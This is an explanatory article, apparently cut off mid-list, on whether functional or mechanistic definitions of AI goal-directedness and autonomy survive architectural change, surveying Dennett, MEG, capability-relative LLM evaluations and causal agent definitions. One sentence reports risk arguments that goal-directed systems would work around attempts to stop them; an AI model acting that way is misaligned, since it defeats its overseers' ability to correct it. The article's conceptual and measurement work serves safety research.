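# Defining AI agents by what they do: whether goal-directedness and autonomy keep their meaning when architectures change

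## What it means to define an agent by function or by mechanism

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them. People call an agent goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, and autonomous to the degree that it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each step. Both terms can be defined in two broad ways. A functional definition classifies a system by what it does, or by the role its inner states play, and leaves open how this comes about. A mechanistic definition classifies a system by its internal parts and processes, such as a stored goal or a search over possible plans.

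Functional definitions are attractive because they seem to carry over from one architecture to another. A system's architecture is its parts, how they connect and how it computes, as distinct from what its makers trained it to do. AI has moved from hand-written search programs to trained neural networks to language models with tools, and a definition tied to one of these would need rewriting each time. Whether functional definitions carry over is less clear than it seems, partly because "function" and "mechanism" each have several meanings.

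### One maze, four builds

Take a system that moves through a maze to a piece of cheese. At every step it receives a description of the maze (the walls, its own position, the position of the cheese) and puts out one move. An engineer could build it in at least four ways:

- A lookup table. The engineer stores a ready-made move for every description the system could receive. The system finds the matching entry and computes nothing further. For any but a small maze the table would be too large to build, so it serves mostly as a limiting case.
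- A search program. The program works outwards from its current square, first to the squares one step away, then to those two steps away, until it hits the cheese. It then traces the shortest path back and makes the first move on it.
- A trained network. The engineer starts with a large web of simple units whose connection strengths are adjustable numbers, runs it through thousands of mazes, and lets a training procedure strengthen whatever led to the cheese. Nobody writes in a rule for finding cheese, and nobody knows beforehand what the training will produce inside.
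- A language model prompted step by step. Scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model, turns the maze into text, asks the model for a move, carries it out and sends back the new position. The model itself learned mainly by predicting text.

All four may take the same path, but we can infer little from one path through one maze about a system's policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation. If the engineer filled in the table by running the search program on every possible description, the table and the program have exactly the same policy. The network and the language model probably match that policy only in mazes similar to those they have encountered.

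### Three senses of "function"

In the plainest sense, an agent's function is its input-output behaviour, or which moves it makes in response to which descriptions. A behavioural definition, the strictest kind of functional definition, is based only on this behaviour. Under such a definition, the copied table has whatever goal the search program has, because both make the same moves for every input.

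Philosophers of mind usually use "function" differently, to mean an inner state's causal role, which is what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that this role, not the material, makes a state a belief or a pain. No particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. A man may believe that it will rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. So a definition by causal role, unlike one by behaviour, has to mention several inner states and how they combine. In the maze, one state would track the cheese, another would track the walls, and together they would produce the move. The search program has such states, and the table does not, because it contains only entries.

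The purpose for which evolution selected a thing, or for which someone designed it, can differ from the goal of the thing's behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the goal of this movement is to stay at a roughly constant level of light. But selection favoured the movement for a benefit that correlates with light level, and Okasha thinks escape from predators is a likely candidate. Similarly, an engineer might train a network to find cheese, but if the cheese was always in the same corner during training, the network might learn to go to that corner instead.

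For a trained system, the closest thing to a selected purpose is the training objective, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the system's function in this sense. For a language model, that objective is mainly to predict the next word or piece of a word. The paper reports experiments by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. GPT-4 is an old model, and the figures for newer ones will differ. Still, a language model might reach the cheese as reliably as the search program in every trial anyone ran, then fail later in situations that only its training objective would have led anyone to test.

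### Purpose defined by behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, made the best-known early attempt to define purpose by observable behaviour. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting the positions of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft fire. Under the essay's definition, behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement tends to no final condition, even though a clockmaker designed it for a purpose. A gun does not meet it either, since a person can fire it at random.

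So the essay already separated a system's goal from its maker's purpose. It also contained the claim of neutrality between architectures in its first form: the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and to living things, while a study of their insides turns up deep differences. (Confusingly for a modern reader, its name for the study of insides is "functional" analysis, which is close to the reverse of current usage.)

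However, the definition does not rest entirely on outward behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues add that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the object's course according to its remaining error. This is hard to reconcile with their own example of a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any correction, which they also class as purposeful. The feedback requirement also classifies the maze systems oddly. Each of the four builds receives a fresh description at every step, so each could turn after the cheese if someone moved it halfway through. A search program that planned its whole path at the start and then followed it without further input could not, so it would fail the requirement despite containing an explicit plan, while the lookup table would meet it.

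Later writers in this tradition relied on two broader properties, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A system is persistent if it makes compensating changes that keep it on course when disturbances within a certain range occur. An experimenter can check both in the maze by starting the system somewhere else or closing a corridor. These conditions are not quite enough, because a marble also ends at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended a definition of this kind, added a further and rather obscure condition to exclude such cases.

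A system's goal is harder to identify when the system fails to reach it. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but it fits the hypothesis that it is after a bird equally well. The obvious solution is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby argues that the most straightforward definitions based on such hypotheticals either meet counterexamples or become empty. Whether or not a better definition can be found, a record of past runs through the maze, especially failed ones, will often leave the goal open, so identifying it requires someone who can change the maze and observe what the system does.

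### The same state in another material, or another algorithm

Philosophers of mind defined mental states by their causal roles, and their main argument was multiple realisability, the thesis that many different materials can realise one mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits the argument to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem capable of pain, although their nervous systems are most unlikely to share one physical-chemical state. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added in 1972 that ordinary functional kinds, such as mousetraps, are multiply realisable too. Philosophers took the computer as their model because one program can run on many kinds of hardware.

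For AI, though, a change of hardware is the easy case. The search program and the network can run on the same chip. What differs between them is how they compute, and to say this exactly it helps to have the levels of analysis that David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed. Ku and colleagues describe three:

| Marr's level | What it covers | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem and its ideal solution | Reach the cheese by the shortest path |
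| Algorithmic | The representations and steps that approximate the solution | Look up an entry; search outwards; whatever training produced |
| Implementation | The physical realisation | A laptop, or a clerk with index cards |

The number of levels is not fixed. Marr (1976) had four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, splits the implementation level into three. The same paper warns that "computational" is used for two different levels. Marr's "computational" level concerns which problem a system solves, whereas "computational functionalism", a position in the philosophy of mind, concerns the algorithm, one level down.

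When AI researchers define an agent by mechanism ("it searches over plans"), they are usually describing the algorithm, whatever chip it runs on. A philosopher's functional definition, which identifies an agent by causal role, often describes the algorithm too, so the two may be describing the same thing under opposite labels.

Putnam's early version of functionalism makes the point precise by treating a mind as a machine completely described by a set of rules. Each rule has the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>", where the S's are the mental states. The rules don't specify a material such as neurons or silicon, so changing the material leaves every state in place. Changing the algorithm may change the states, even if every input still yields the same output. The search program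 and the table copied from it behave identically, but their machine states have almost nothing in common. The program passes through states such as "these squares visited, these still to try" on its way to a move, while the table needs only one state and a very long list of inputs and outputs.

Putnam later turned this argument against his own theory. In 1988 he argued that systems can share a mental kind even if their computational states differ, just as they can if their physical composition differs. If he was right, a causal role needs a looser description than a list of machine states. Instead of "a list of squares still to try", the definition could require "some state that varies with the position of the cheese and affects the move". The network may well have such a state, and so may the language model (or the model together with its scaffolding, which raises the question of where the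 system ends). If the definition is loosened further, to "whatever leads from the cheese being on the left to a move left", it becomes a behavioural definition, and the lookup table qualifies as well.

Much of the dispute between functional and mechanistic definitions is about how finely to describe a system. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's complaint that defenders of multiple realizability describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes it easy to find one mental state in many brains. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives a case where the details mattered. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see, which looked like one function in two kinds of tissue. Sceptics replied that the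 ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomical features of visual cortex. On that reading, the experiment didn't quite show the same function in different kinds of tissue.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) points out that a chess machine can give its move as pixels, as a spoken phrase or by pushing a piece, and it makes no difference because people translate easily between them. This shows that the output fits any medium, but not that different media could support the process behind it. Likewise, four systems that all output "left" in the maze need not realise the same process.

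Lawrence Shapiro turned the question of fineness into a dilemma, which the older encyclopedia entry also sets out. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because colour does not affect how they remove corks. If two devices do differ in the properties that affect how they perform their function, few interesting generalisations will hold of both, and the ones that remain are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps catch mice. This is a serious but probably not fatal objection to a definition of goal-directedness broad enough to include all four maze systems. Temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a solid, and even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature, yet generalisations about temperature are far from dull. The example also suggests a compromise, with one functional concept and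 a separate account of the mechanism for each architecture. Jaegwon Kim proposed a similar approach for psychology, called local reduction, although he took it to mean that no single psychology covers every structure.

### Three questions for any definition

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program encodes the goal and guides the process. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so judgements about goals must rest on behaviour. Okasha finds the objection weak because it confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people can tell. He seems to be right, and the confusion is easy to repeat with AI. That is a reason to ask separately whether each definition still applies to a new architecture and whether anyone can still measure what it defines there.

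A criterion can apply to a system and still be hard to check. An engineer can check whether the search program contains a search over plans by reading its code. A trained network also either contains one or does not, but finding out is a research problem. Outsiders may not be able to examine the network at all because, as Ku and colleagues note, many of the leading companies do not release their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Behaviour is then often the only evidence. Persistence is easier to measure across all four builds, provided the experimenter can rearrange the maze.

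Shapiro's dilemma also raises the question of whether a definition still supports the predictions people wanted it for. For Daniel Dennett, successful prediction is the only test of whether a system has beliefs and desires, but prediction matters for mechanistic definitions too. It matters especially in AI because people who argue about risk often refer to "goal-directed systems" without naming an architecture. They predict that such a system will look for new means when the old ones fail, work around attempts to stop it, and keep to its goal in situations its makers never considered. All four maze systems might count as goal-directed because they all reach the cheese. But if every corridor were blocked and there were a gap in the outer wall, they would face a situation the engineer hadn't provided for. The table would have no entry for it, and the search program would find the gap only if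 its map extended beyond the wall. We wouldn't know what the other two would do without testing them.

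## The behavioural view: a system has a goal if the goal predicts what it does

On the behavioural view, a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps to predict what it does. An engineer could predict the search program's next move in the maze by stepping through its code. She could also assume that the program wants the cheese and knows where the walls are, find the shortest path herself, and expect the first move on it. This second method works just as well for the lookup table copied from the program, so on this view both have the goal of reaching the cheese.

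### The intentional stance

Dennett calls the shortcut the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which people predict from the laws of physics and what the system is made of, and the design stance, in which they predict from what the parts are for. People change stance when another gives better predictions, or the same predictions for less work. A player facing a chess program can't follow its calculations, but she can ask which move would be best for an opponent that wants to win.

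In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts anything that people can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Lancaster University's teaching notes, *Instrumentalism 2*, list three characters he uses as examples. Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally performs the same way with a different design. Dennett considers them three versions of one intentional system.

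The best reason to accept this view is that predictions from goals can succeed even when the physical details vary widely. Lancaster University's notes, *The intentional stance*, quote Dennett's comparison of a Martian, who charts the physical paths of everything involved, with an Earthling, who predicts from what people want and believe. The Earthling's success would seem marvellous to anyone without the intentional stance, because so many different paths lead to the outcome she predicted. Similarly, "it is after the cheese" describes something that the search program and a well-trained network share and that a description of either mechanism would leave out.

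In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds what he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything common to all these behaviours that isn't also found in behaviours unrelated to food, but the goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat seems a much weaker candidate for having a goal, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

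In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary for people working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), replaces the question of whether a system is an agent with the question of how much sense it makes to treat it as one. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best explanatory tool available for language models, and notes that researchers already use intentional vocabulary throughout their experiments. They may do so out of habit, so their usage is weak evidence unless the vocabulary also improves their predictions.

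### Shimi's argument from identical behaviour

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, defended the stricter claim that two systems which always behave alike must be equally goal-directed, even if one contains a giant lookup table and the other contains a little person who makes the decisions.

He started from why people want the concept, which is to know whether a goal-directed AI system would be safe and whether a system without goals could compete with it. He argued that safety and competitiveness depend only on behaviour. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two equally safe and competitive systems could differ in goal-directedness, and the concept would no longer predict the properties people care about. He stated that this assumes different degrees of goal-directedness always lead to different degrees of safety or competitiveness.

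By "behaviour" Shimi meant what the system would do in every possible environment. Nobody could observe all of that, so he thought someone with the source code should use it to compute how goal-directed the system is, even though the code is not part of the definition. Similarly, an engineer may examine the crystals in a steel beam to find out what load it will bear, although the claim that it bears ten tonnes is not about crystals.

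Shimi later gave up much of this. Richard Ngo objected that goal-directedness is only one of several things that determine safety, and John Wentworth objected that it may be a cause of behaviour and so need not be defined by it. Shimi agreed that the argument from prediction probably fails. He also came to think that he had misunderstood the opposing view. Its defenders can accept that behaviour is what matters and still hold that people must think about a system's insides to say which features of the behaviour matter. Shimi disagreed with this view too, but said he had no conclusive argument against it. He still held that identical behaviour means identical goal-directedness. He later denied that this made him a behaviourist, since the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires. His aim, he said, was to work out the range of behaviours that people worry about in goal-directed systems.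 He pointed out that even a definition by structure would need this, because it would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways.

Without the argument from prediction, the claim about identical behaviour is closer to a stipulation than a conclusion. The stipulation is reasonable for anyone who wants the concept of a goal only to predict behaviour. Oddly, though, someone who knew a system's complete behaviour would have nothing left to predict. The concept is useful to people who have seen some of the behaviour and want to infer the rest, so a usable version has to work from samples.

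### Agent or device: a comparison by probability

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. A device description gives a rule from the system's inputs to its outputs, and an agent description gives the function the system optimises. Every system has descriptions of both kinds, and the calculation gives the probability that an observer should assign to each kind after watching the system act.

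In their experiment, a triangle moves around a small grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell there are 24 combinations, and so about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rules, each of which the device may follow with occasional slips.
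2. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal (one of the four balloons) and an error rate. The agent takes a best move towards its balloon except when it slips.
3. For each family of hypotheses, they work out how probable the observed moves would be, averaged over all the members of the family.
4. They give the two families equal odds at the start and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

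P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agents) / [P(moves | agents) + P(moves | devices)]

The table gives the results for six paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the average from step 3, so a lower score means a better explanation. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
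| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal may switch | Agent, if the goal may switch |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

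For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. For the roundabout path to the blue balloon, they are nearly 100,000 to 1, even though the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed. The odds are higher because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and few simple rules would get there at all. So a system can clearly count as an agent on this test even if it pursues its goal inefficiently.

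Some of the other results depend on which hypotheses the experimenters included. The path that changes direction looks like a device's until they allow agents to switch goals. The experiment never tested whether the wall-following triangle's path fits the goal an onlooker might give it, "wants to avoid walls", better than the rule, because that goal was not among the four candidates. The method classifies the random path as a device's mainly because it offers only two options.

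The calculation does not refer to how the system computes, and Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to a system that does no search. The Go program AlphaGo contained a policy network that could play at a high level without looking ahead at possible games. A description of the network as a device is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so it is far shorter to describe it as an agent that wants to win at Go. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola.

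These judgements need a measure of simplicity, and it's hard to choose one that is fair to both agent and device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues consider giving each device description less weight the longer it is in bits. This may favour devices, because a device description can include a general-purpose planner along with a goal, so it never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. If computing time also counts against devices, the bias may shift towards agents, whose planning time isn't counted, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of an agent's goal twice. This correction is rather arbitrary, and observers who corrected differently could disagree about whether the same network is an agent.

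### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures goal-directedness as a quantity, whereas Orseau and colleagues sort systems into two categories. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A policy is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its actions better than assuming every action is equally likely.

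To apply this, they need to know what an optimiser would do, and they don't want to assume that it is perfect. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves exactly this average and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This gives one model of behaviour for each level of competence, with no assumptions beyond the goal and the level. In a maze, or any other problem where the current situation contains everything relevant to the next choice, a single number β, the rationality parameter, distinguishes these models. At β = 0 the model chooses at random. As β rises, it favours better actions more and more strongly, and if β is negative it favours worse ones. The definition is then

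MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(action | situation) − ln (1/n) ) ]

U is the utility function, π is the system's actual policy and π<sub>β</sub> is the model policy for that U and β. There are n possible actions at each decision, and the sum runs over all the decisions. E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats of information.

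Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be in either square, and the mouse can tell where it is. The mouse moves towards the cheese 90% of the time. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

- The best-fitting model also chooses the cheese with probability 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10.
- Its average log probability for the mouse's actual moves is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.
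- A uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- The difference, 0.368 nats, is the mouse's MEG.

In the paper's example, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that succeeds half the time scores zero, and one that always succeeds scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. We can also read the score as evidence for the goal-based model over pure chance. Over twenty independent choices, a mouse that succeeds 90% of the time would typically provide about 7.4 nats of evidence, or odds of roughly 1,600 to 1.

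MEG measures how well the goal predicts the behaviour, not how predictable the behaviour is. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but its MEG for cheese is zero, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict its moves. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that seeks it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can distinguish the two by making the score negative when behaviour does worse than chance.

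When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a whole class of functions. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested this version and the one for a known utility function on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. MEG fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier. The best possible policy's score for the known function then fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of optimisation. Its highest score over the whole class stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so still looked strongly directed towards those particular squares.

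The two formal versions treat simple mechanisms differently. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal's predictions with those of rules, which makes a thermostat a borderline case. MEG compares the goal's predictions only with a uniform guess, so a thermostat that always switches the heating correctly should get the maximum score for every decision, as the perfect mouse does. Someone who shares Bennett's view of thermostats will think that score too high.

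### A maze with no cheese, and a goal that nobody can miss

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test MEG with deliberately awkward cases. In one, a mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random can't be distinguished from one pursuing cheese optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence.

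MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system's MEG is zero for any utility function it cannot affect, which covers this case. If nothing the mouse does changes the utility, all policies achieve the same average. The most random policy with that average is the uniform one, and its advantage over a uniform guess is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, which doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this is a much weaker complaint than the original one, because a measure that gives every mouse zero doesn't wrongly attribute a goal to any of them. An empty maze provides no evidence either way, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that MEG measures evidence and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

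In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the same proof applies, since the mouse's choices lead to different intermediate states, and they think the answer depends on how one sets up the model. The proof seems to hold up better than they suggest. It relies on all policies achieving the same average utility, which is true if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole. If arriving sooner is worth more, the policies differ in average utility and MEG can be positive, but in that case the mouse can aim to arrive sooner.

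### When failure comes from inability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try hard to find the cheese and still choose correctly only 55% of the time. Its MEG would be close to zero, and the score would not distinguish it from a mouse with an excellent sense of smell and little interest in cheese. This matters especially for language models, which often fail at tasks because they lack the ability.

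Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure goal-directedness relative to capability. They define it as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's capabilities − random result)

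A score of 1 means the model uses its capabilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's skills would allow one of 17 cm, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. It has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over chance, so it scores 0.75. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skills allow.

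To find out what a model is capable of, they split a task into subtasks and test each one separately. In their simulated world, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model can measure a block as often as it likes, with random errors of around 10%. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
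- Plan and execute: work out the two towers and also build them, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

For information gathering, the researchers first measured each model's error when its only task was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of this size on every block and picks the two that seem tallest. The agent's average result is the best that could be expected of the model, given how accurately it measures.

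They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks (three, four or five). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness but appeared to fall a little short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower from the single readings. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when they also had to plan them, which lowered their scores. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but left a large gap.

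The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two simpler measures: how readily a model rebuilt a fallen tower, and how many measurements it took when measuring was the only task. This suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model, at least within one blocks environment. All eight models have since had successors. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length before answering because these often made up the environment's replies.

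It is less certain that the stable property is goal-directedness. Combining several skills without reminders may be a separate capability, and a model that lacked it would score low however committed it was to the task. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models in their logs nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the subtasks, although some needed a nudge to look beyond their first arrangement of blocks. They also checked whether long conversations were to blame by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. But leading a model through the steps also removes the need to coordinate them, so the check doesn't show whether the models lacked goal-directedness or the ability to combine skills. Everitt and colleagues also raise the possibility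 that training has given models competing aims, such as finishing promptly. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that scores low because it measures once and moves on might be pursuing a different goal quite efficiently.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that measuring relative to capability could also deal with the black hole, and with a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. But in both cases the best achievable result equals the result of acting at random, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined score is arguably right, since neither system has a chance to reveal a goal through its behaviour.

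*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats capability as a confounder, and first puts its agent through standard capability tests. The researchers then changed the environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also went beyond a purely behavioural method by examining the agent's internal activity with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read particular information out of a network.

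### Any architecture, but only with a list of goals

None of these definitions refers to a search, a stored goal or any other internal part. They require only a boundary around the system, a set of inputs and a set of actions, so they apply to all four maze systems and to future architectures. An evaluator can apply them to the language model with or without its scaffolding.

To measure goal-directedness, someone has to choose which goals to test. Orseau and colleagues considered four, and Everitt and colleagues considered only the one in the prompt. MEG can search a large class of utility functions, but someone still has to choose which variables those functions depend on, and a system may be strongly directed towards a variable that was left out. Including every variable is also a problem, because if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy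 gets the maximum score. This is one form of the argument that any goal fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

They do help somewhat with goals far in the future. If a system can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcomes as towards the later one. An evaluator who suspects a system has plans for next week can therefore look for evidence tomorrow, provided she measures all the earlier outcomes through which the plans would have to work.

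In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to avoid relying on a list of named goals. They generate random reward functions, including sparse ones that reward only a few states, and ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising such a function than from being chosen at random. In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, they could train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart, and the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. For a language model, however, they trained the classifier on the model's internal activations, which made the behavioural measure partly mechanistic.

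Calculating MEG also requires access to the system's environment. A record of what the system did is enough for one half of the calculation, but the other half requires running alternative policies in that environment to see what they would achieve. This is easy in a grid but may be impossible in a company's computer network. The calculation is even harder when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for one piece of cheese, where the best move for each depends on how the other decides. There is no single optimal policy to compare a mouse with until someone makes assumptions about its rival.

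The definitions support predictions best in situations like those the evaluator measured. MacDermott and colleagues admit that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they differ in the first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. Two goals can also receive the same score in the measured situations but predict different behaviour elsewhere. For the network trained with the cheese always in one corner, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" get the same MEG in mazes of that kind, and more data from those mazes would not show which goal predicts the network's moves once the cheese is elsewhere.

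## The causal view: an agent would act differently if its actions had other effects

An experimenter can test whether a system acts for the sake of an outcome by changing how its actions lead to that outcome and seeing whether it starts to act differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe very well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

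Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices could mistake the rock for an agent, because it uses only what a system actually did. The rock is probably a poor example, since "it stays where it is" is a simpler description than any goal. The lookup table from the maze is a better example. Its goal describes its behavior far more briefly than its entries do, yet no entry would change if the moves began to have different effects.

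### Events, mechanisms and a mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

The model has one variable for each event: the mouse's choice, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each event also has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the event depends on earlier ones. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy for the choice, the slipperiness p for the position, and the distribution q for the cheese. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, and here making the ice more slippery does not move the cheese. An agent's policy is an exception, because it responds to other mechanisms.

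With the original numbers, a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The best choice changes with the mechanisms as follows:

| Change to the mechanisms | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice reverses most moves (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
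| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese no longer depends on position | Same as left | Same as right | No difference |

The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and examines the mouse's policy after learning has finished. Pushing the mouse sideways in one later trial changes an event but not the mechanisms, so the mouse has nothing to adapt to.

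The experimenter can then identify decisions and utilities without assuming beforehand which variables they are:

1. Change one mechanism, hold all the others fixed, and check whether another mechanism responds. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese distribution.
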